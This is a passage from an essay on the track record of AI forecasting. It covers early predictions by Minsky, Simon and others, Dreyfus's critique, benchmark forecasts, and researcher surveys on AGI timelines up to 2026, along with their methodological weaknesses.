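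Minsky was bolder in a panel discussion, also in 1961. He said an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Minsky also offered to bet that a 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories asked how long he would have to wait to collect. Pierce later chaired the committee that ended most American funding for machine translation.

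Minsky's clearest failed prediction dates from 1967. He was convinced that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, in the middle of the AI winter.

An often-quoted prediction appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, in an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, the robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to Darrach, Marvin Minsky told him that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would then teach itself, reaching genius level within months. Other researchers supposedly thought this a little optimistic and estimated fifteen years.

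Minsky denied saying it. According to the histories Muehlhauser checked, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, recalled that many of Darrach's direct quotes were imaginary or badly out of context. He also said that Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, but that the team never showed him a demonstration because they were changing computers during his visit.

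The article gives little reason to trust Darrach. He misspelled Shakey's name as "Shaky", called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that with the right equipment the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions, although it had trouble with straight corridors.

Minsky's memory is also imperfect evidence. He later claimed to have shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no similar statement by McCarthy before 1977 or by Minsky before 1981. McCarthy may have been more hopeful at first. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded his Stanford laboratory in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

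Still, three to eight years is far shorter than the generation Minsky had written about in 1967, and the figure comes from a careless reporter whose sources objected, so it isn't good evidence of what Minsky believed. The 1967 prediction can be used instead, because it is in his own words and also failed.

### Doubters in the 1960s

Most early AI papers did not predict when human-level machines would arrive, and some leading scientists said they expected a long wait. J. C. R. Licklider, who later directed ARPA's computing office, wrote in 1960 about people and computers working as partners until machines could think on their own. An Air Force study had estimated that machines would begin to do militarily useful thinking in 1980. Licklider took this to leave about fifteen years for the partnership, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

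Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had helped to propose the Dartmouth workshop, so he was not hostile to AI. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable job and groups of components worked together. Neural networks work roughly this way. In 1963 he wrote that he expected nothing spectacular from artificial neurons for a decade or two unless someone made a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Shannon's reputation was probably higher than Simon's or Minsky's at the time, but the optimists' predictions have been more quotable.

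The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed criticism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that AI researchers kept succeeding quickly on a simple version of a task and then having unexpected difficulty with the real one. They treated the early success as a first step towards general intelligence, much as alchemists had taken their early results as progress towards making gold.

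Dreyfus thought the difficulty arose because people do not think by following explicit rules. They notice what matters in a situation without checking everything else, and they tolerate ambiguity. A good chess player notices a promising part of the board first and only then starts counting through moves, rather than counting through all the possible ones. Dreyfus believed programmers could not write this ability down as rules.

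Muehlhauser judged that Dreyfus's report had been largely right about the programs of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons, although he had expected it to be weak because it applied continental philosophy to computers. He admits that anyone reading it now knows how the following decades went. He also found that the few researchers who replied had often misrepresented Dreyfus's arguments. Dreyfus made this easier by writing that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the day.

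### Chess and Go

Dreyfus's report mocked a chess program that had lost to a ten-year-old, but in 1967 Dreyfus himself lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. His critics took him to have said that machines could never play good chess. He protested that he had only described the programs that existed when he wrote the report, and he had given no date by which computers would or would not play well.

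The failure of the early programs supports Dreyfus more than Deep Blue's victory thirty years later does. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and relied on search far more than on anything like a grandmaster's perception of the board. Dreyfus was right about how people play, but he underestimated how well a machine could play by a different method.

After the match, Go became the usual example of a game that computers could not play. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking two moves ahead means considering 62,500 sequences rather than 1,225. Writing a formula to judge who is winning is also much harder in Go. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol,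 one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

Hut was only a Go enthusiast, but a specialist also guessed too late. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that it would take maybe ten years for a program to beat a top player, though he added that he did not like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in less than two. Coulom had seen steady progress with the existing methods, to which DeepMind then added deep learning. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was ahead, so its search could ignore almost all other lines of play.

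This is close to the skill that Dreyfus thought programmers could not write down. They still haven't written it down. AlphaGo's networks learned it from human games and from playing against other versions of the program. The result fits his argument against hand-written rules but contradicts the broader claim that digital computers can't acquire such a skill.

### Forecasts of test scores since 2021

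Forecasters now also predict how AI systems will score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. These predictions can be checked within a few years, with less dispute over whether they came true.

In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned experienced forecasters to predict AI performance on four benchmarks. On MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected the best system to score about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it scored 50 per cent. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, where they expected 57 per cent and the best system scored 67.5 per cent. But they overestimated how well image-recognition programs would resist deliberately distorted pictures.

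The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 in which the median AI expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record on other questions, expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

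The Institute later asked a panel of experts to forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. Their median forecast for the best score on the hard problems in 2026 was 14 per cent, but a system reached 33 per cent. The size of this miss is uncertain because the benchmark's problem sets change, and a score on one set is not strictly comparable with a forecast about another.

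Developers choose which benchmarks to work on and put more effort into popular ones, so scores can rise faster than general ability. Surprising results also get more attention than accurate forecasts. Even so, these forecasters could have predicted rapid progress and mostly predicted too little, so a habit of discounting AI predictions would have made their errors worse.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

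Some recent forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* describes, almost month by month, a scenario in which a leading company automates programming and then AI research in 2027 and has machines far more capable than people by the end of that year. The group did not present 2027 as a certainty, and some of its members gave later median dates from the start.

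In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the numerical measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. Most of the descriptive predictions, such as those about how companies would use AI agents, were roughly on track. One incorrect prediction was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would reach 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. Leading systems scored about 75 per cent that summer.

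At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an event it places two years away would take about three years and one month. That calculation is too simple for the later chapters, because the scenario assumes that AI will speed up its own development. The early shortfall could shrink if that happens, but otherwise the delay could be much longer than a year. The 2025 results hardly test this assumption. The group also graded its own work, though it deserves some credit for publishing numbers others can check.

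### The main predictions compared

| Prediction | Date due | Outcome | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | Very little, though Deep Blue won a match and not the title |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | Missed; a program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 | What is important, and whether the computer must choose the problem |
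| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed | One general machine, or a different machine for each job |
| Good, 1962: machines start an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed | He called it a guess and described a lesser outcome |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | About 1992 to 1997 | Missed | The length of a generation, and what "substantially" covers |
| *Life*, 1970: average human intelligence in three to eight years | 1973 to 1978 | Missed | Whether Minsky said it, which he denied |
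| Dreyfus, 1965: computers cannot match the way people think | None | Right about the symbolic programs of the day; computers later won at chess and Go | Whether "digital computer" includes machines that learn |
| Hut, 1997: computers may need a century or more to win at Go | 2097 or later | AlphaGo won in 2016 | He said "may" |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: about 13 per cent on MATH | June 2022 | 50 per cent | Very little |
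| Forecasting Research Institute's panel: 14 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 2026 | 33 per cent | Which set of problems counts |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: its measurable predictions for the first year | End of 2025 | About 65 per cent of the predicted speed | How to combine different measures; the group graded itself |

### Collections of predictions

These cases are famous partly because they went wrong, so they can't show how often predictions fail. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection, 257 predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

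Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the year itself if someone gave a year with a 50 per cent chance. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date, and he invited others to repeat the exercise with their own rules. He also counted his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, though he said he no longer stood by it.

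The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more, but many were about 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the predictions by people Armstrong and Sotala labelled experts, 21 of 62 were 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of 33 by non-experts. One cynical explanation is that predicting human-level AI in twenty years makes someone's work seem relevant, and their career will be over before anyone can catch the mistake.

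They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the theory fit the data poorly.

The most quoted conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable predictions, suggested that expertise was useless here, but it was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of, say, a model or an argument, but not whether the person making it was an expert. Exactly 62 predictions had the "expert authority" label, the same as the supposed number of experts.

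This put several people in both groups, including Good, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who counted as experts when they gave no reasons and as non-experts when they did. Marcus Hutter, a physicist turned AI researcher, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

Armstrong then counted again, using four groups that Grace's project had defined by occupation:

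| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, and a milder version of the cluster appears in all but one of them. The numbers are small, and we cannot tell from them who is more accurate. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, which could explain the top row even if they have no special insight.

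Armstrong and Sotala also pointed out that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, which they took as a sign that newer predictions shared the same faults. This is a fair warning, but the comparison can't show much more. If AGI arrives in 2035, a 2015 prediction that it was twenty years away will have been correct, even though the same prediction failed when made in 1960.

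Grace's project made its own version of the data, described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The project removed duplicates, summaries of surveys and some statements that were not about general intelligence, then added a few missing predictions. The result was the 65 predictions that Muehlhauser examined. In the median prediction, human-level AI becomes more likely than not after 2037. More than half of these predictions therefore can't yet count as failures.

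In this version, people before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future, but all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, the probability of this would be (½)⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. The pioneers seem to have been unusually optimistic, even compared with later people who made public predictions.

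Muehlhauser worries that the collection came from a few connected circles, and about 70 per cent of it had just three sources. Five predictions were from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 were from a close-knit group of futurists who had discussed these questions together since the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists. A further 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, with people as different as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the group of futurists. The collectors may simply have gathered the predictions that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser thinks that people from the machine-learning community might have assembled quite a different set.

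Public predictions are also biased toward early dates because someone who doesn't expect human-level AI for a century has little reason to announce it. AI Impacts compared public predictions with polls of similar people. In about half of the comparisons, the polls gave later dates, typically by about a decade, and in the rest the two roughly agreed.

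## Surveys of researchers since 1972

Surveys avoid some of the bias in public predictions because they include people who would never have announced a date. Researchers' answers have varied widely since the first survey in 1972, but their average date for human-level machines has moved much closer since 2022. A change of wording can move the average by decades, so the dates are less reliable than they look. Pollsters have seldom asked whether present methods can lead to AGI. When they did, more than half of the respondents thought that scaling would probably fail or that AGI needed a breakthrough.

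### Michie's poll of 1972

In 1972 Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory Lighthill was then reviewing, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Twenty-seven per cent expected this within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent after more than 50 years (the figures are rounded). AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* describes the group as "not especially optimistic".

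Michie's poll of 67 people in or near the field casts doubt on the claim that everyone in early AI expected thinking machines soon. His figures suggest that at most about a quarter of them agreed with the scientists who told Lighthill that year that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s. Michie was defending his budget at the time, so he had no reason to make his colleagues look cautious. But the poll came too late to show what researchers thought around 1960, when Simon and Good made their boldest predictions. Some of the 67 may have lowered their expectations by the time they were polled.

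Most of the answers were too early. The 20-year forecasts expired in 1992 and the 50-year forecasts in 2022, when hardly anyone claimed that such a machine existed. If the answers between 20 and 50 years were spread evenly over that range, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. The poll is good evidence that not all researchers were optimists, but the less outspoken majority also forecast poorly.

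### Small polls from 2005 to 2012

In the next survey on AI Impacts' list, from 2005, 26 technology experts predicted human-level AI in 2085. A year later, the organisers of a Dartmouth conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original workshop asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41 per cent said in more than fifty years and another 41 per cent said never.

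Other groups gave much earlier dates. Most attendees polled at a 2009 conference on AGI expected human-level machines within a few decades. At a 2011 conference in Oxford on the effects of advanced AI, the median respondent gave such machines an even chance of arriving by 2050. People who travel to an AGI conference usually already believe that AGI is worth working on, while many at the Dartmouth anniversary had lived through the AI winter after 1987. These polls were very small, and one of them surveyed the readers of a blog.

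The economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts he met how far their own specialty had moved towards human ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. This method avoids asking experts to name a date, but it assumes that progress is steady and that they can judge how much remains.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

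The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked for the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, first published in 2016) reports that the median respondent gave an even chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

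They had written to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. Attendees of AGI conferences sent 72 of the replies, a response rate of 65 per cent. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers replied, and their median date for an even chance was 2050. The enthusiasts therefore had a large influence on the overall figure of 2040, but the ten-year gap is small compared with the disagreement within each group.

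### The AI Impacts series

Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with the first. The surveys use the strict version of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents should ignore tasks for which being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and consider only whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone uses them.

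AI Impacts asked a different set of respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent chance.

| Year of survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
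| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts conducted the newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the fullest press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after the project removed people it had invited by mistake. The answers are nearly two years old and predate most of the systems people now argue about.

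The dates in the table come from an average of the respondents' forecasts and are not a typical researcher's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. If one person gives HLMI a 90 per cent chance by 2040 and another gives it 10 per cent, the average curve reaches 50 per cent in 2040, though neither thinks the chances are even. Grace and colleagues also warn that the larger sample of 2023 made the average more precise but did not bring the respondents closer to agreement.

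Still, forecasts have shortened considerably. In 2016 the average researcher gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 45 years, about as long as the median in Michie's poll. By the end of 2024 that had fallen to 18 years. Until 2022, the forecasts fit the joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away. Almost all of the change came after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

It is harder to tell whether respondents had learned something about how much work remained or were simply impressed by recent progress. AI Impacts also asked about particular tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that takes payments, and 32 of these questions were identical in 2022 and 2023. The expected dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years earlier. Eleven of the 32 dates moved later.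 Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. If researchers had based their HLMI dates on the tasks that machines still could not do, the two sets of dates should have moved together more closely.

Researchers' forecasts for full automation are even less stable. The predicted date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in a little over a year. No discovery in 2023 can have brought the automation of all work half a century closer, so much of that change probably reflects how little anyone knows.

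### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts asked every question about dates in two ways. Half the respondents named the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that HLMI would be feasible by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

Both questions ask for points on the same probability curve. Someone who thinks in 2023 that there is an even chance by 2043 should answer "20 years" to the first and "50 per cent" to the second. The two groups were random samples of the same researchers, so their averages should have been nearly the same. But the group given fixed probabilities put an even chance at 2040, while the group given fixed years put it at 2057.

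The 17-year difference between the two kinds of question is larger than the 13-year drop that made the 2023 survey famous. Nobody knows which answer is closer to what respondents believe. Respondents who must name a year for a 90 per cent chance of HLMI have to suppose that it will almost certainly come, which may make all the dates feel nearer, whereas those asked for a percentage for ten years ahead can give a small number without that assumption. The headline date is an average of the two results. A survey organiser who asked only one kind of question would have reported either 2040 or 2057 with equal confidence.

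The wording can't explain the whole change over time, however. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, and even the fixed-years group of 2023, the more cautious half, gave 34, so researchers did expect a shorter wait than they had a year earlier.

### All tasks and all occupations

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, and stranger. A hospital porter's job, for example, consists of moving patients, fetching equipment, reading instructions and talking to nurses. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, so they can do the porter's job. The same goes for any other occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible at about the same time as HLMI, but in 2023 the respondents put it 69 years later.

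Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks, but they point to two differences in the questionnaires. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which should make its dates somewhat earlier. Before the question about all occupations, AI Impacts asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has thought about "every task" in the abstract. People may also interpret "every task" as "every task of the kind computers do".

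The second set of answers may be more thoughtful for that reason, but newspapers almost always quote the first. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) admitted that its date for HLMI "biasedly" left out the occupations question. The date also depends on how the answers are combined. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave an even chance of full automation within 100 years, or by 2116. The combined forecast for the same survey was 2136.

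The 2023 survey of AI researchers produced four dates for an even chance of machines overtaking people: 2040, 2047, 2057 and 2116. Grace and colleagues calculated another date with a method like Hanson's. They asked respondents how far their own area had come toward human level since they started working in it, then assumed progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years. The answers from Hanson's acquaintances had implied centuries, but he asked only a few people, before deep learning had shown much of what it could do.

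Rewording questions also makes it difficult to link surveys into one series. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Baobao Zhang and colleagues changed many of the questions in their 2019 follow-up. Their results therefore do not fill the gap between 2016 and 2022.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the most recent large survey of dates for AGI. The panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Both dates depend on an unusual definition of AGI and on a condition that people often omit when they quote them.

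The Institute defines AGI as a commercial product that outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. A system that only equalled an average accountant, lawyer and programmer would fail. The test is otherwise easier than AI Impacts' HLMI, which has to be cheaper than people and also covers surgery and house wiring. The eight-year gap between 2042 and 2050 therefore doesn't show that the Institute's panel is more sceptical than AI Impacts' respondents.

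The condition is that AGI arrives before 2100 at all, and the Institute counts it as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it exists. The median expert gave this a probability of 80 per cent. If it does happen, the median expert gives a 25 per cent chance that it will have happened by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is then about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. For an even chance overall, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional date would be 2057 or 2058. (This is only a rough conversion, because it treats the medians of separate answers as though one person had given them all.)

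Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked a group of experts whether scientists would agree by 2040 that someone had achieved AGI. Experts may argue for years about a machine that already meets the definition, so agreement could come later than AGI itself. The centre's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports that 45 per cent called agreement by 2040 likely and 49 per cent unlikely. The 45 per cent is a share of the experts, not a probability, so it doesn't show that they were more optimistic than the Institute's panel, whose figures imply a chance of about 20 per cent by 2039. Each expert who answered "likely" may have thought the chance only slightly better than even.

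The panel's shorter-term forecasts have been too cautious, and not only about LiveCodeBench Pro. The research group METR measures AI systems by how long a human expert would need for the software tasks they can complete. In the same survey, the Institute asked what length of task the best system would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

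### Can present methods reach AGI?

Respondents who give the same date for AGI may disagree about how it will come about. One who says 2045 may expect larger versions of today's systems to be enough, while another may expect researchers to find something new by then. The best-known survey to ask about this was part of AAAI (2025), a study of the field by 24 researchers. It covered seventeen topics, and 475 people took part. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

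Seventy-six per cent of the report's respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

Much of the press reported this as a finding about large language models. The Decoder used the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, though the article itself refers to existing AI systems in general. A caption to an AFP story by Tom Barfield also referred to language models instead of current approaches. The survey question was broader, since current approaches also include image recognition, robots that learn by trial and error, and programs that reason with logic. A respondent who doubted language models but had high hopes for robots that learn could have answered "likely".

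The question was also narrower than people suppose, because it concerned only scaling. Someone who thought that language models needed a better form of memory or a new way of training should have answered "unlikely" even if they expected AGI within five years. The result is strong evidence that the respondents did not believe scaling alone would lead to AGI, but much weaker evidence that they thought the field was on the wrong track. It doesn't show when they expected AGI.

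Not all 475 respondents necessarily answered the questions on AGI, because they could choose their topics. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose AI with a physical body. If the questions on AGI attracted as many people as those on reasoning, the 76 per cent would be about 200 people. The sample also leaned towards older traditions. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8 per cent thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. Researchers at the companies that build language models would be unlikely to agree. But the AAAI's members include people who have watched several approaches succeed on small problems and then stall, so their doubts have some basis in experience.

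AI systems have improved a great deal since March 2025. The gold-medal results in mathematics came that July, and METR's measure roughly doubled between 20 April and 8 May 2026, from an hour and a half to just over three hours. Most of the methods behind these results were already in use when the AAAI asked its question, including training language models to reason at length before they answer. Respondents who expected those methods to soon stop improving were wrong, but those who thought they would keep improving without ever reaching AGI have not yet been refuted. The abilities that the AAAI report lists as missing are a better guide to whether the methods can reach AGI than a poll is.

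The closest later equivalent is a small survey by the news site Cybernews, which polled 103 authors of AI papers in the first days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4 per cent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 per cent thought they might be. For superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, 69.6 per cent thought a breakthrough was needed, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

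The difference between 76 and 52 per cent does not show that researchers have changed their minds, because the two surveys had different respondents and questions, and Cybernews offered a middle option. With 103 respondents, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way even for a random sample, which this probably was not, so the true share could be below half.

The survey is more useful for showing how respondents' views on method relate to the dates they expect. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. On that definition, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years, a total of 66 per cent. In the same survey, 52.4 per cent said AGI needed a breakthrough. The two shares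 add up to 118.4 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of respondents must have given both answers. Some may have ticked boxes carelessly, but a researcher can consistently believe that an essential idea is missing and that somebody will find it soon.

### Who answers, and what their answers are worth

All these figures are opinions, mostly from people who chose to reply. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15 per cent of those invited had answered the 2023 survey, and that researchers with no interest in the dangers of AI might not have opened it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises a similar concern about researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do.

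Differences in response rates could have a large effect on the results. If a third of all AI researchers expected AGI soon and were twice as likely as the others to fill in a questionnaire about it, they would make up half of the replies. Grace and colleagues compared the people who replied with those who did not and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This suggests little bias in such things as where people work, but no such comparison can show what the people who did not reply believe.

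Even a perfect sample would show only what researchers think, and, as Grace and colleagues point out, they are trained to build AI systems rather than to forecast. Researchers who had taken their first degrees in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those from North America in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Both groups read the same papers, so something other than technical evidence affected at least one group's dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were just as divided on the more specific question of whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at 30 per cent or less.

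Most of Michie's respondents predicted dates that were too early, while recent panels have mostly expected AI to reach particular test scores later than it did. Nobody can therefore correct a survey date by adding or subtracting a few years. Surveys are good evidence that experts disagree and that AGI within twenty years is now an ordinary opinion among them, but they can't establish that it will happen.

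The people closest to the newest systems are also the least represented in the surveys. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its latest round probably underrepresents the leading companies, because they now publish less in the venues from which it draws its names. That could matter, since *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, found that academics were more sceptical than people at the leading laboratories that AI would improve itself explosively. The laboratory staff know about results that outsiders haven't seen, but their salaries and shares also depend on the answer.

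## What the builders have said about the route, 1955 to 2026

Researchers who predict when AGI will arrive have often also discussed how they expect to reach it. Very few have claimed to have a plan for building it. Most have claimed to have a promising method, and some of the best known have admitted that an essential idea was missing. The boldest claims are recent. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and two senior executives said in September 2026 that it had arrived.

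### The Dartmouth conjecture

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The conjecture does not imply that anyone has such a description.

The proposal's four signatories had settled little about the topics they listed. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but admitted that nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out examples. Research on networks of artificial neurons had produced partial results but needed more theory. They suggested that creative thinking might be competent thinking with some controlled randomness added, and called this conjecture attractive but "clearly incomplete". They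 also expected a truly intelligent machine to improve itself, and thought some schemes for this were worth studying.

"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) said that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of them. Hardware mattered more than this implied, at least for chess, since Deep Blue won by searching far more positions than any computer of 1955 could have examined.

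McCarthy and colleagues had several methods they thought worth trying, but no construction plan or explanation. They promised only a significant advance on one or more of their problems if ten people worked together for a summer.

### The symbol-system hypothesis

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon offered a theory for symbolic AI, proposing that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

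In their definition, symbols are physical patterns that combine into larger structures called expressions, and a symbol system has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. A chess program does both, since it stores one pattern that designates the position on the board and another that designates a procedure the computer can run.

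Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that people can organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. They meant intelligence of human scope, which lets a system act in any real situation in ways that serve its ends and adapt to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

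Under this hypothesis a suitable organisation exists, but the hypothesis doesn't specify that organisation, so it isn't a construction plan. If the right program were just 1,000 binary digits long, it would be one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, programs of that length, and knowing that one of them works would hardly help anyone find it. Newell and Simon themselves compared their hypothesis to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells. Biologists learned from that doctrine where to look, which transformed their field, but nobody could have used it to build an animal.

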